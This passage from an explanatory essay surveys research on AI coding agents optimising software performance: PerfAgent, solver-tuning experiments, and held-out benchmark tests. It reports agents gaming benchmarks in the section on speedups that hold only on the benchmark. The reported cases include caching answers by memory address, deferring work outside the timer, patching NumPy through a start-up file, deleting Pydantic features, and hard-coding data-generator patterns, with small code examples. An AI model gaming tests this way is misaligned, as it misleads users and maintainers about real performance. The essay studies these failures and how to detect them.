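Some of these failures come from the agent framework. *PerfAgent* describes a framework designed to correct three of them: missing the bottleneck, stopping early and testing too little. Before the agent starts, the framework runs a profiler that covers compiled code as well as Python, and a language model condenses the output into a summary of where the time goes. Whenever the agent submits a patch, the framework rebuilds the project, runs the tests that the patch could affect, profiles the code again and prompts the agent to continue, for up to five rounds. It then keeps the fastest patch.

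GPT-5.1 went through this process on the `numpy.char.replace` task. Its first patch made the workload 1.4 times faster and its second 2.36 times, both by adding shortcuts around the existing code. But the profiles still showed time spent creating a separate object for each string, which such shortcuts could not remove. In the third round, the agent took the same approach as the expert and wrote a dedicated routine in C, which raised the speedup to 5.56 times. The fourth round raised it to 5.87 times by removing a repeated scan of each string's length. The fifth patch was slightly slower, so the framework discarded it. Without this guidance, GPT-5.1 in OpenHands had stopped at the first shortcut it found.

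The researchers also tested the framework with different parts switched on and off. The table gives the share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 matched the expert, after deductions for cheating. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a random sample of 100 tasks from SWE-fficiency.

| Setup | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
| Repeated rounds, with timings only | 29.4% | 46% |
| Repeated rounds, with timings and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
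| Repeated rounds, with timings and profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| Full PerfAgent | 39.2% | 74% |

On GSO, about half of the total gain came with the repeated rounds, before the agent saw any profiles, which is more evidence that agents stop too early. Profiles helped further, especially when combined with tests. Tests without profiles made the GSO result worse. The reason is unclear, though chance may be part of it because GSO has only 102 tasks.

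How the agent gets the profile also matters. When the researchers only explained in the prompt how to use the profiler and let the agent decide whether to use it, the agent scored 16.7% on GSO, no better than OpenHands. Running OpenHands five times and using the hidden tests to pick the best patch was a poor substitute for better information. It scored 26.5% and cost about $11 per task, compared with $2.88 for PerfAgent.

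Before the deduction for cheating, GPT-5.1 in PerfAgent scored 44.1% on GSO, the same score the Stanford lab lists for the newer Claude Opus 4.7. The two teams used different machines, so the tie may be a coincidence. Still, a low GSO score may reflect the framework as much as the model, and a team that improves its framework may find speedups that the same model missed.

The full framework did nearly twice as well on SWE-fficiency-Lite as on GSO, partly because GSO has hidden workloads, while SWE-fficiency times only the workload the agent has seen. GSO is also harder because its experts changed code outside Python in 59% of the tasks, compared with 12% in SWE-fficiency-Lite.

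### One known fix per task

All of these benchmarks measure recall against one expert speedup per task. A task counts as solved if the agent matches the expert, no matter how many other improvements remain.

The expert's fix is sometimes far from the best one available. One GSO task concerns the image library Pillow, which needed to count the frames in a TIFF file. The old code loaded the frames one after another, and the time it took grew with the square of their number. The expert added a simple check. o4-mini, a model that failed nearly all the other tasks, rewrote the count to jump from one frame's header to the next, reading only a few bytes each time, so the time grows in proportion to the number of frames. The expert had missed this algorithmic improvement, and an agent that only matched the expert would have received full marks without finding it.

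Individual agents routinely stop when another agent could still find a faster version, so they fail by the standard of exhaustion. Chen and colleagues examined ten published sets of agent patches, each from a different model or configuration, for the 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency whose expert patches had passed every replay. On 384 tasks, or 85%, at least one agent patch matched or beat the expert's. No single agent comes near that rate. Even GPT-5.2, which beat the expert more often than any other model that Ma and colleagues tested, did so on only 52% of SWE-fficiency's tasks. The two percentages cover different sets of tasks, but the gap is large enough to support the conclusion. A better framework doesn't fully solve the problem. PerfAgent did much better than OpenHands on GSO overall, but OpenHands matched the expert on seven tasks where PerfAgent did not.

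The 85% is optimistic because it counts only the best of ten patches, chosen after the fact. The other 66 tasks were mostly near misses. Some agent made the code faster on all but one of them, and the best patch typically reached 85–88% of the expert's speedup. In 32 of the 66, that patch used the same broad kind of optimisation as the expert but carried it out less thoroughly.

In these tasks, the agent learns from the workload which operation is slow and that somebody managed to speed it up. An engineer responsible for a whole codebase has the harder job of starting with profiles, traces and user complaints and deciding what is worth investigating. Chen and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include this step. Until benchmarks do, an agent's score probably overstates the share of improvements it would find if given only a repository and told to make everything faster.

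Agents may also have seen the expert patches in training, since the patches are public and models learn from public code. To check for this, Sehgal and colleagues compared each model's results on tasks from before and after its training data ends. They found no consistent drop. All three models they checked did better on tasks from the three months after that date than on tasks from the three months before it. But all three did worse on tasks from more than six months after the date than on tasks from more than six months before it. GPT-5's average speedup, for example, fell from 1.17 to 1.05. Either memorisation or a change in the mix of tasks could cause such a fall.

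## Experiments on solvers that experts had tuned by hand

In several experiments in 2026, researchers asked agents to improve solvers that experts had already tuned by hand. A solver is a program that handles one kind of mathematical problem. These experiments came closer to ordinary work on mature code because they did not start from a speedup that an expert had already found.

*Agentic Algorithm Engineering* (Bader, Chhabra and colleagues, 2026) used VieCut, an open-source program for the minimum cut problem that three of the six researchers had built. A graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges), each with a weight. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its value is the total weight of the edges between the groups. The minimum cut is the one with the smallest value. In a computer network where every cable has weight 1, that value is the smallest number of cables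 whose failure would split the network in two.

VieCut first runs a fast approximate method to get a good upper bound on the answer. Then, in each round, it merges neighbouring vertices that no cut below the bound could separate. When only two vertices are left, it has the answer. On real-world graphs, the original version had been up to 2.5 times faster than the fastest earlier solvers on one processor thread and up to 12.9 times faster in parallel.

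### The VieCut experiment

The agent, Claude Opus 5, ran the usual loop of editing, testing and timing, but before each change it also wrote down a testable hypothesis of the form "changing X improves Y by roughly Z, because ...". Predicting the size of the effect let the agent skip experiments that were not worth running, and when a prediction was wrong, the agent learned that it had misjudged which parts of the code took the most time.

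The agent kept a change only if all 53 benchmark instances ran to completion, every instance gave the same minimum cut as before, and the geometric mean of the running times fell. It also dropped changes that added a lot of complexity for a small gain. It could change anything in VieCut's source files, but not the benchmark, the input data or the timing method. It logged its failures and the reasons for them so that it could build on them later.

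Over two sessions, one for a single thread and one for 32 threads, the agent ran 44 experiments and kept 23 of the changes. This cost about $350 in model usage. The speedups depended heavily on the kind of graph:

| Instances | One thread | 32 threads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 real-world graphs | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 33 generated graphs | 6.26 | 127 |
| All | 3.44 | 21.49 |

(The 32-thread figures leave out four generated graphs that the old code could not solve even with two hours and a terabyte of memory. The new code solved them all.)

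The real-world graphs are dense parts of web and social networks, some with billions of edges. VieCut's developers had tuned it on graphs of this kind. The generated graphs come from families earlier researchers designed to test minimum cut programs, and most are worst cases for programs that merge vertices. Bader and colleagues enlarged the graphs in each family until VieCut took seconds or minutes, then kept the three slowest instances. So they tested the agent largely on inputs they had chosen because the old code was slow on them.

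The overall figure of 21.49 reflects this mixture more than what any user would experience. With equal numbers of real and generated graphs, it would have been about 14. Someone who runs VieCut on social networks can expect a figure closer to 1.28 or 1.63. That is still a good return on $350, given how much work the experts had already put in.

### A queue with 160 million buckets

The most valuable single-threaded change shows that well-tuned code can still have a huge inefficiency. In each round, VieCut visits vertices in order of how strongly they are connected to the ones it has already visited. It chooses the next vertex using a priority queue, which returns the waiting item with the highest key. The developers had proved that keys never need to exceed the current bound on the minimum cut. Because the keys are also whole numbers, the queue can have one bucket per possible key, which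 makes finding the next vertex very fast.

In simplified Python (the real code is C++), the agent made this change:

```python
# before: one bucket for every possible key
queue = [deque() for key in range(bound + 1)]

# after: a binary heap when there would be too many buckets
if bound > max(num_vertices, 10_000):
    queue = []    # heap: one entry per waiting vertex
else:
    queue = [deque() for key in range(bound + 1)]
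```

The minimum cut is at most 89 on the 20 real-world graphs, so fewer than a hundred buckets are enough once the bound is good. But one of the generated graphs has 8,000 vertices and a minimum cut of about 160 million. An empty bucket takes roughly a kilobyte, so the queue needed about 200 GiB of memory to keep track of at most 8,000 vertices. VieCut rebuilt the queue in every round.

A binary heap is slightly slower per operation, but its size depends on the number of vertices, not on the value of the cut. With the heap, the running time on this graph fell from 215 seconds to 3.5 seconds, and memory use fell from 202 GiB to 2.2 GiB. The change sped up the whole benchmark by a factor of 1.54. It is an algorithmic improvement because it removes work that grew with the cut value, but it required no invention, since VieCut already included a binary heap as an option.

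Several other large gains came from removing unnecessary work. VieCut kept every intermediate graph in memory, although it needs them only when a user asks which vertices lie on each side of the cut. Updating a single graph in place gave speedups of 1.28 and 1.22 in the two parts of the code that had kept them all. For graphs with fewer than 10,000 vertices, the first phase was meant to be approximate but already computed the exact answer, which VieCut then computed again. Returning the first answer gave another 9% gain.

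For some choices, the best option depended on the graph. When many threads search the graph at once, they can share a list of visited vertices, which avoids repeated work, or keep private lists, which can reveal more vertices to merge. Private lists are about ten times faster on the random graphs, while a shared list is several times faster on the real-world ones. The agent made VieCut try both in the first rounds and continue with the better one.

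### What the agent left in VieCut

Bader and colleagues say that the agent did not invent a new algorithm. They tested the new code only on the 53 instances that the agent had tuned it on, and nobody has yet measured the speedups on held-out graphs. Matching the old answers on those instances does not prove that the code is correct everywhere, so one of the researchers read all 23 accepted changes.

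The missing test matters more for the cutoff of 10,000 than for the queue that no longer grows with the cut value. The queue change should help on any graph with a very large cut, but the agent fitted the cutoff to these instances, and another number might suit other graphs better. One change that relied on a similar cutoff made the dense graph families about 5% slower, and the agent kept it because the average still improved.

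There is also a large improvement that might be available and that nobody has tried. Over the past decade, theorists have published minimum cut algorithms whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of edges. (Monika Henzinger, one of VieCut's developers, co-wrote one of them.) According to Bader and colleagues, nobody has implemented the recent ones. Take the largest of the generated graphs made of two interleaved cycles, with 65,536 vertices and 131,072 edges. If each round merges just one pair of vertices, VieCut needs around 65,000 rounds and on the order of ten billion steps. One of the published algorithms needs a number of steps proportional to m log² n, where m is the number of edges and n the number of vertices. Here that is

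131,072 × 16² ≈ 34 million.

Both figures ignore constant factors, which could wipe out the advantage. Still, the rules allowed the agent to replace whole components with different algorithms. The loop may have made such replacements less likely, because the agent made one minimal change at a time and reverted any that did not help immediately.

The first session did not find every improvement, even among small changes. VieCut stored each edge in a 40-byte record, 16 bytes of which were for an unrelated part of the package. Those bytes were there throughout the first session, but the agent removed them only in the second, for a gain of 13% at 32 threads. They may have slowed the program less on one thread, where there is less competition for memory.

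### When the task asks for a new algorithm

A second group of developers also used Claude Opus 5 and got larger gains on a mature program in ordinary use (Poličar, Špendl and Hočevar, 2026, *Is manual software optimization a thing of the past?*). The program was openTSNE, a highly optimised library that Poličar had helped to write. It implements t-SNE, which, like UMAP, draws a flat map of data with many dimensions.

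The agent worked overnight on the slowest phase and ran the project's 174 tests after each change. It tried about 60 ideas and kept 34. With 500,000 data points, that phase ran 4.4 to 7.7 times faster. It normally takes 80–90% of the total running time, so by Amdahl's law the whole program should run about 2.6 to 4.6 times faster.

This is much more than VieCut gained on its real-world graphs, so a mature codebase can still have more than a little left to find, even on the inputs it was built for. Poličar and colleagues report no test on held-out data, but most of the changes were general, such as a better memory layout and more parallel work. The agent also simplified the mathematics of one stage. None of the 34 changes altered how the running time grows with the amount of data.

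In another of their experiments, the agent did produce a new algorithm. The task was to count graphlets, small patterns of connected vertices that biologists use to describe networks. Tomaž Hočevar, one of the three researchers, developed the standard tool, Orca. They asked the agent for a new implementation that scaled better and matched Orca's counts exactly, and it produced one after several hours. On a network of human proteins with 340,000 connections, the new program took 13 seconds, while Orca took 35 minutes, about 160 times as long. On random graphs, Orca's running time grew with roughly the cube of the number of edges, and the new program's with roughly the square.

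The same model invented something new for graphlet counting but not for VieCut. Graphlet counting may have had more room for a new idea, but the instructions also differed. For VieCut and openTSNE, the agent had to improve existing code step by step, while for graphlet counting it could start afresh and had to improve the scaling. A team that only asks an agent to speed up its current code may never learn that the agent could have found a better method.

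### Better answers in the same time

In November 2026, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, published a larger study with the held-out test that the VieCut experiment lacked. They used problems for which no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case. A solver for such a problem searches until its time runs out and returns the best answer it has found. The measure is therefore the quality of the answer within a fixed time, expressed as a gap:

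gap = 100% × (result − best known result) / best known result

Lower is better, and a negative gap means that the solver beat the best known result.

The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each in its own agent framework. An agent received a solver written by experts and a set of development instances, and decided what to change. The researchers then froze the agent's finished program and ran it on new instances, which were also larger for the two classical problems.

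One of these problems was flow-shop scheduling, in which every job passes through the same machines in the same order and the solver chooses which jobs go first. Suppose job A needs one hour on the first machine and three on the second, while job B needs three hours on the first and one on the second. Both jobs are done in five hours if A goes first, and in seven if B does. The real instances had hundreds of jobs and up to 60 machines.

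The agents developed their changes on instances with 100 or 200 jobs, and the gains held on unseen instances with 300 to 800 jobs. On these larger instances, the original solver had a mean gap of 2.05%. GLM-5.3 reduced it to 0.45%, GPT-6 Astra to 0.53%, Kimi K3 to 0.69% and DeepSeek V4 Flash to 1.08%. The agents reorganised how the solver searches rather than only adjusting its parameters.

The models were still far from finding every improvement, though. Lv and colleagues also asked three of them to write a flow-shop solver from scratch. All three new solvers beat the best known results on average, with mean gaps on the unseen instances between −0.22% and −0.46%. DeepSeek's model had the worst result when improving the expert's solver and the best when starting from scratch. (Its improvement run stopped after 41 rounds of evaluation instead of 50, which seems unlikely to explain the difference.)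 So the model could write a much better solver than the one it reached by changing the expert's code.

Starting from scratch was no general remedy. The study also covered three problems from the ROADEF/EURO Challenge, a contest in which companies set real planning problems:

- In glass cutting, the agents started from a solver based on the 2018 winner's. The best of them reduced the waste on unseen instances from 5.34% to 5.19%. The best solver written from scratch wasted 18.7%.
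- In truck loading, Kimi K3 improved a solver that had come sixth in 2022. On the instances that every program could complete, its gap to the best contest results went from 0.42% to −0.29%. The solvers written from scratch produced plans that cost at least 20% more.
- In planning maintenance for a power grid, the supplied solver returned a valid plan in only 24 of 45 runs on unseen instances. The agents' improved versions managed 27 to 38. The solvers written from scratch managed 44 or 45, and two of the three also found better plans than the original.

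The expert's design contained knowledge that the agents could not recreate in glass cutting and truck loading, but they did better without that design in flow-shop scheduling and grid maintenance. An agent or its user has no obvious way to tell whether the expert's design will help, except by trying both with and without it.

### One number in a travelling salesman solver

The second classical problem was the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The supplied solver was EAX, a strong genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of complete tours, 300 by default, and repeatedly combines pairs into new tours, replacing old ones with better ones.

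As a control that needed no AI, Lv and colleagues reran the original program with a population of 100 and changed nothing else. The table shows the mean gaps. The development instances had up to 19,402 cities, and the held-out instances had between 21,215 and 47,608. Each instance had an hour of running time.

| Solver | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Original EAX, population 300 | 0.371% | 2.241% |
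| Original EAX, population 100 | 0.0217% | 0.014315% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0060% | 0.014367% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0048% | 0.0203% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0084% | 0.0511% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0035% | 0.0734% |

All four agents greatly improved on the solver's original settings, but none beat a control that changed one number. If the best known tour were 1,000 km long, the original solver's tour would be about 22 km too long, and the control's would be 143 metres too long. The best agent, Kimi K3, was level with the control at 144 metres, and the other three were worse.

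The smaller population probably helps because of the one-hour time limit. Processing 300 tours takes longer than processing 100, and on a big map the hour runs out before the larger population has settled on good routes. The results for individual maps fit this explanation. On a map with 21,553 cities, the population of 300 did better, with a gap of 0.0015% against 0.0054% for the population of 100. On the largest map, with 47,608 cities, the population of 300 did much worse, with a gap of 7.47% against 0.09%.

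Lv and colleagues report that the agents changed the population's configuration, the starting tours, the choice of which tours to combine, and the schedule of the search. None of the agents changed the core method for combining tours. It is unclear how much each change contributed, but on large maps the agents' changes together did no better than the single change, and usually did worse.

The agents' extra changes helped on the development instances, where all four beat the control by a wide margin. But the agents had adapted the solver to maps of that size and to a time limit of 15 to 20 minutes, and the benefit did not carry over. A cautious engineer could have avoided this using the development instances alone. Reducing the population to 100 cut the gap by a factor of 17 on those instances too, so this simple change was easy to find and justify.

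GPT-6 Astra had the best result of the four in development and the worst on the held-out maps. The two largest maps in the set account for 79% of its total gap. Without them, its mean gap would still be about 0.017%, roughly double the control's on the same maps. These results are weak evidence about which model is better, because each agent had one attempt and GPT-6 Astra ran at medium reasoning effort while the others ran at high or maximum. They are stronger evidence that ranking candidates by their scores on the instances used for tuning can put them in the wrong order.

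### Settings that no longer fit

The queue in VieCut and the population in EAX posed similar problems. In both programs, a default that suited smaller or different inputs became very inefficient on new ones, and an existing option fixed the problem. Agents are good at finding such mismatches because they will profile a program on inputs that its developers never considered. In VieCut, the agent made the simple change and measured it separately. In EAX, the agents combined it with other changes, and only the researchers' control showed that the other changes added nothing on large maps.

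How much an agent appears to improve on existing code therefore depends on the baseline. Even the travelling salesman solvers that the models wrote from scratch beat EAX at its default setting on the held-out maps, with gaps of 0.40% to 2.20% from the best known tours. At the better setting, EAX came at least 28 times closer to those tours than any of the models' solvers. Before crediting an agent with an improvement, a team should spend an afternoon trying the old program's existing settings on the new workload.

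Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, saw a similar effect in software for designing computer chips. One of their eight trials used a program that rewrites circuits to make them faster. Agents sped up the program by having it evaluate candidate changes in batches. Part of the advantage disappeared when the researchers later compared the new version with stronger alternatives.

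General-purpose solvers also leave room for improvement because they cannot exploit every peculiarity of a problem. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write specialised scheduling programs and compared them with commercial solvers. On ten related instances with 100,000 operations each, one agent-written program came within 1.8% of the lower bound every time, while two leading commercial solvers given the same time were 2.4% to 5.8% above it. The agent had developed the program on only one of these instances. On two of the ten, the program's schedule matched the lower bound, so no better schedule exists. But on a set of problems with transport robots, where the robots' travel times mattered little, the commercial solver CP Optimizer did better than the agent's program.

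The scope of the task also matters. Zhu and colleagues found that agents made progress on narrow questions inside mature chip-design tools. In one tool that simplifies circuits, an agent traced the source code and proved that 9 of the 40 operations were redundant. Removing them saved work and left the results unchanged on all 66 test circuits. The researchers also asked agents to improve a complete placement tool, which decides where every component goes on a chip, by 5%. The agents produced theorems and sped up parts of the tool, but it missed the 5% target on both sets of benchmarks because its parts interact so closely that improving one does not reliably improve the final layout.

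## Speedups that hold only on the benchmark

The agents' changes to EAX at least helped on small maps, but other changes help only on the benchmark itself. A benchmark shortcut, which researchers often call reward hacking, raises the measured score by exploiting the test without making the software faster in general. An agent can find one without planning to cheat, because the optimisation loop keeps every edit that lowers the measured time, whatever the reason.

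### How the number falls while the software stays slow

The easiest method is to store answers. A single timing is noisy, so benchmarks usually run the same code on the same input many times. A function can exploit this by doing the work once:

```python
answers = {}

def fast_solve(data):
    key = id(data)                  # where the input sits in memory
    if key not in answers:
        answers[key] = solve(data)  # the slow part, done once
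    return answers[key]
```

If the benchmark calls `fast_solve` 1,000 times and reports the median, it measures the time to look up a stored result. Someone who calls the function once per input gains nothing. They may also get wrong answers, because a program can change the contents of `data` without moving it in memory. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that reported speedups of more than 1,000 times this way on code for graphics processors. In a NumPy task described in *PerfAgent*, the code used the stored answer only on very large inputs like those in the timed workload, so the project's own tests never caught it.

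An agent can also move work outside the timed period. One matplotlib task timed a method that rotates shapes. The agent made the method record the angle and postpone the matrix calculation until another method needed the result, which never happened in the timed script. On graphics processors, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) found agents bypassing the timer or exploiting the timer's repeated runs. It also checks for work hidden in a separate queue.

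Other shortcuts rely on properties of the test data. In a task from GSO, the agent had to speed up the selection of rows from a data set. If the row numbers are consecutive, the library can copy one block, which is about 100 times faster than collecting rows one by one. The expert compared every row number with a counter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at three:

```python
# expert
consecutive = all(r == rows[0] + i for i, r in enumerate(rows))

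# agent
n = len(rows)
consecutive = (rows[-1] == rows[0] + n - 1 and
               rows[n // 2] == rows[0] + n // 2)
```

If a user requests rows 10, 11, 12, 99 and 14, the agent's check passes and the user gets row 13 instead of row 99. The tests used either regular ranges or random row numbers, and random row numbers almost never pass the check by accident.

Shetty and Jain (2025) describe this case and some cruder ones. OpenAI's o3 added a file that Python runs at start-up, which made the test load a different copy of NumPy with a faster function patched in. The benchmark never ran the code o3 was supposed to improve. A Gemini model sped up the data-validation library Pydantic by deleting the code that let users save certain objects to disk.

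People were tailoring code to benchmarks long before agents. Luu recalls that Sun made one program in a standard processor benchmark 12 times faster with a compiler "optimisation" aimed at that program. *Fair Benchmarking Considered Difficult* (Raasveldt, Holanda and colleagues, 2018) describes a database prototype from a leading conference paper that had the number of result groups for a TPC-H query written into its code. Gaming a large suite of benchmarks used to take skilled engineers a lot of time, but now anyone can do it by running an agent in a loop.

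### A month-long regex experiment

Luu demonstrated this in August 2026 with a regex engine called FRE. A regex (regular expression) is a pattern for searching text. The fastest general-purpose regex engine is probably the regex crate, a Rust library. Luu left an agent in a loop for a month with almost no supervision and told it not to overfit. After a couple of weeks, FRE roughly matched the Rust crate on rebar, a fairly comprehensive suite of regex benchmarks. After another couple of weeks, it was 1.4 times faster.

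Luu then compared the engines on a held-out set of benchmarks from ripgrep, a text-search tool. FRE was about 10 times slower on the cases that finished. On others, its running time grew so fast that Luu gave up waiting. Anyone relying on the rebar score would have overestimated FRE's relative speed by a factor of about 14.

Next, Luu told the agent that its work would be judged on a held-out set. The improved engine finished every case and was only about 2.4 times slower overall. But a coding agent had put together these benchmarks, and Luu thought some of them made little sense. On the ones that seemed to matter, FRE was 4 times slower.

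These numbers are rough. Luu aimed to write the essay in half an hour, found problems in two benchmarks after a minute or two with each, and warns that there are probably more. Luu has also tried mentioning a held-out set only a few times, so it may not work in general. But measurement errors would have to be very large to turn a tenfold slowdown into a speedup.

### The GenDB-V dispute

The dispute over GenDB-V is harder to settle, because both sides agree on what the code does. Lao and Trummer (2026), in *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V*, had Claude Opus 5.5 write database code for particular queries and data, along with proofs that the code returns correct results. They tested the code on the 22 TPC-H queries and six more about company filings, and compared it with Umbra and DuckDB, another analytical database. When the agents designed both the storage and the query code, the geometric-mean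 speedups ranged from 22x to 61.3x. When the agents had to leave the data in plain columns in its original order, they ranged from 1.84x to 5.49x.

Neumann, who works on Umbra, objected to both results on Database Architects in November. Memory bandwidth rules out the larger speedups for an engine that reads all the data. Neumann traced them to structures the agents had prepared for each query at load time. One was a list of suppliers sorted by account balance. A query for the 100 suppliers with the highest balances that also meet certain conditions could go down this list and stop early. The query took 0.73 milliseconds, compared with 165 milliseconds in the plain-column version.

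Lao and Trummer's rules allowed this. They banned stored answers, totals and joined tables but permitted sorting and indexes, which database administrators also use. The comparison was still uneven, because Umbra and DuckDB ran with their default storage layouts. As with EAX, tuning the older systems to the same workload might close part of the gap.

The plain columns looked like a fairer test, but there Neumann found knowledge of the TPC-H data generator in the code. The generator numbers orders in a fixed pattern, using only eight of every 32 possible numbers. The agents had turned the pattern into a formula that gives an order's position without a search. In simplified form:

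```python
def find_order(key):
    row = 8 * (key // 32) + key % 32 - 1  # true of generated data
    if orders[row].key == key:
        return orders[row]
    return slow_general_search(key)
```

Order 33, for instance, is in row 8, counting from zero. In a real shop, someone might delete the first order. Every later order would move up one row, every guess would be wrong, and the program would have to use the slow method. This never happens with generated data, so the slow method had no effect on the reported times.

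The third line includes a check because GenDB-V accepts code only if a separate program, the verifier, proves that the code gives a permitted answer for every database that fits the declared structure and every allowed query parameter. An agent can therefore rely on a guess only if the code tests it and handles the case where it is wrong. Lao and Trummer examined code from Bespoke OLAP, a system that also uses agents but checks their work by testing, and found wrong answers on valid inputs for 16 of the 28 queries. One program failed when an order had 70 lines because it was written to handle at most 64.

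The proof guarantees that every query finishes eventually, given enough memory, but it places no limit on running time. For one TPC-H query, the original code compared order lines with one another whenever they were not sorted by order. The order-line table has about 600 million rows at the size Lao and Trummer used. Comparing every row with every other row would take 3.6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or about 11 years at a billion steps per second.

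Jiale Lao replied in the comments that Neumann's observations were correct. Lao wrote that GenDB-V is meant to use knowledge of the workload, because it builds an engine for one customer's data, queries and hardware, and that a general engine such as Umbra could take over whenever a check fails. But Lao agreed that guessing where the generator puts each key was unfair, and promised to restrict the agents to properties that the storage creates, or that the customer declares and the system checks. Neumann answered that the paper's call to stop handcrafting engines presents GenDB-V as a replacement for them, although GenDB-V will always need a handcrafted engine to fall back on.

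On 3 December, Lao and Trummer released a revised paper with a new step. An agent looks for assumptions in the finished code, builds realistic databases that break them, and rewrites the code and its proofs to cope. The original code had done badly, as Neumann predicted. It was extremely slow in 595 of 750 runs on the attack databases and in 1,215 of 5,060 held-out runs, meaning that it exceeded the time limit or took more than ten times as long as the faster of DuckDB and Umbra. The rewritten code had no such failures. On the original data it was only 8% slower than before, and still 5.69 times faster than DuckDB and 2.22 times faster than Umbra. (The bandwidth limit of 1.9 does not apply to that last figure, because it concerns the total time for all queries on another machine.)

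Most of the plain-column gain remained without the fragile assumptions, so they seem to have added little speed. These results don't cover the custom storage that produced the speedups of 22 times and more. The agents also wrote a general engine that accepts any query in a large subset of SQL. In the first version of the paper, this engine was 1.27 to 1.52 times faster than Umbra. That range is a much better guide to what someone with unpredictable queries could expect.

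### Catching shortcuts automatically

Neumann found the formula by reading the code, but few people have time to do that for every patch an agent writes. GSO has automated part of this work. For each patch, its detector compiles the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short set of criteria for telling an improvement from a shortcut. GPT-5 then classifies the patch several times independently, and the detector uses the majority verdict.

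In November 2025, Shetty and Jain reported that on average 30% of attempts by recent models were shortcuts, and 18% were shortcuts that also passed the correctness tests. For o3, the latter figure was as high as 30%. Deducting shortcuts moved o3 from second to sixth place on the leaderboard, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. The models took these shortcuts even though Shetty and colleagues had instructed them not to tailor changes to the test script. Most of the shortcuts were too crude to count as successes, which is why the rate was much lower, at 1–5%, at the 95% threshold.

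Those rates describe models from 2025, and there is no similar survey of the newest ones. *PerfAgent* reports that GSO's detector flagged 18 of GPT-5.1's patches for 100 SWE-fficiency tasks when the agent was given only timings. On GSO, discounting flagged patches removed five of the full framework's 45 apparent successes. That is about 5% of all tasks but one in nine apparent successes, and the second figure is much more worrying for a team about to merge such a patch.

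Better models have not solved the problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that it detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same agent framework. The tests used general software tasks, so the rate for performance work may differ.

Careful test design seems to help a lot. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tightened a benchmark for GPU code, then had two models examine the 453 programs that still beat the standard version. Both models flagged the same six, and human reviewers confirmed four of them as shortcuts, less than 1% of the 453.

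Shetty and Jain refined the GSO detector by manually checking hundreds of the shortcuts it had flagged. This is a good way to find false alarms, but it can't reveal shortcuts the detector missed. The detector also needs an expert's patch for comparison, which a team looking for new improvements doesn't have.

Shortcuts also do more damage the longer an agent runs. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that once an agent had found an exploit, its later attempts tended to inherit it. An agent that always continues from the fastest version so far may spend the rest of its run building on a fake speedup.

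### What a held-out workload has to change

Measuring on a held-out workload avoids much of this investigation, because a stored answer is useless on an input the agent has never seen. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) generates inputs at grading time and uses different ones for the correctness and speed checks, so a function can't save results during the first check and return them during the second. Before coding agents existed, *Surprise Benchmarking* proposed testing databases on unknown queries because developers had tuned their systems too closely to TPC-H.

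But new inputs don't help if they share the property that the agent exploited. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) included a task in which a program searches for a match in its input. The agents could read the script that generated the practice inputs, and it always placed the only match within a certain window. Twelve final answers, seven by Qwen3.8-27B and five by Kimi K2.7, searched that window first. They would have passed on any number of new inputs from the same script. The benchmark detected them using a second, hidden script that also placed a match earlier in the input.

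The held-out test in the first GenDB-V paper had a similar gap. It changed only the values that users fill into each query, such as a date, not the data. On TPC-H with 32 threads, the geometric-mean time was 17.6 milliseconds for new values and 18.2 for the ones the agents had seen. A test like this can't reveal that a program depends on where the rows are. To detect that, someone has to consider what might change in use, such as the size, order or distribution of the data, and vary it in the test.

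The build and runtime settings may need to vary too. In controlled replays for *Accelerate Bench* (2026), the same source code ran from 0.29 to 2.12 times as fast as the baseline, depending partly on those settings.

A held-out workload also becomes part of the tuning if an agent sees its score on that workload after every edit, or if a person uses the score to pick the best of 50 versions. The final measurement needs inputs that did not influence which version was chosen.

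### Specialisation or shortcut

*SpecBench* (2026) defines a shortcut as a change that improves the public score without improving a private one. This definition is easy to apply, but the result depends on how the private workload is chosen. Much of GenDB-V's specialised code may pass if the workload consists of later queries from the same customer, but the same code fails if it consists of arbitrary queries on arbitrary data. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) notes that some shortcuts closely resemble profile-guided optimisation, the accepted practice of tuning a program for the way people have been using it.

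The matplotlib rotation illustrates the difficulty. GSO's detector flagged it because the timed script never used the rotated matrix. But a program that turns a shape 100 times before drawing it would save work, since it could add up the angles and calculate one matrix instead of 100. In *KernelBench-Verified*, the two flagged programs that reviewers cleared had fixed data sizes written into their loops, which is normal in GPU code.

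Lao's rule is a sensible starting point. If a program always adds new orders at the end of a file, its developers can rely on the file being in order of arrival, but they can't rely on orders being sorted by price just because those in a test file happen to be. The code also needs a tolerable way to handle a failed check. Handing the query to Umbra would be tolerable, but an 11-year search would not, even though both would return the correct answer.

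Specialisation of this kind is becoming affordable. Luu thinks FRE is not worth using as a general library, but it beats the Rust crate in some cases. A company with one unusual text-search problem might reasonably have an agent write an engine for it. NumPy's maintainers have far less freedom to specialise, because their users have little in common and most never tell them what their data looks like. A change that exploits one user's data could be a real improvement inside that user's company but a benchmark shortcut if made in NumPy.

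## Re-running the speedups that agents claim in pull requests

When an agent submits a speedup to a project as a pull request, the maintainers have to decide whether to believe it. *Merged, Not Measured*, a study that Zhenyu Qi and colleagues published in September 2026, includes a typical case from cal.com, an open-source program for booking appointments. A function that works out which time slots are free took about 6 seconds when it had to process hundreds of date ranges, because it compared each new slot with every slot it had already found. The coding agent Devin changed the inner loop so that it could stop early. In simplified form:

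```python
# before: check every existing slot
for start in new_starts:
    for slot in slots:
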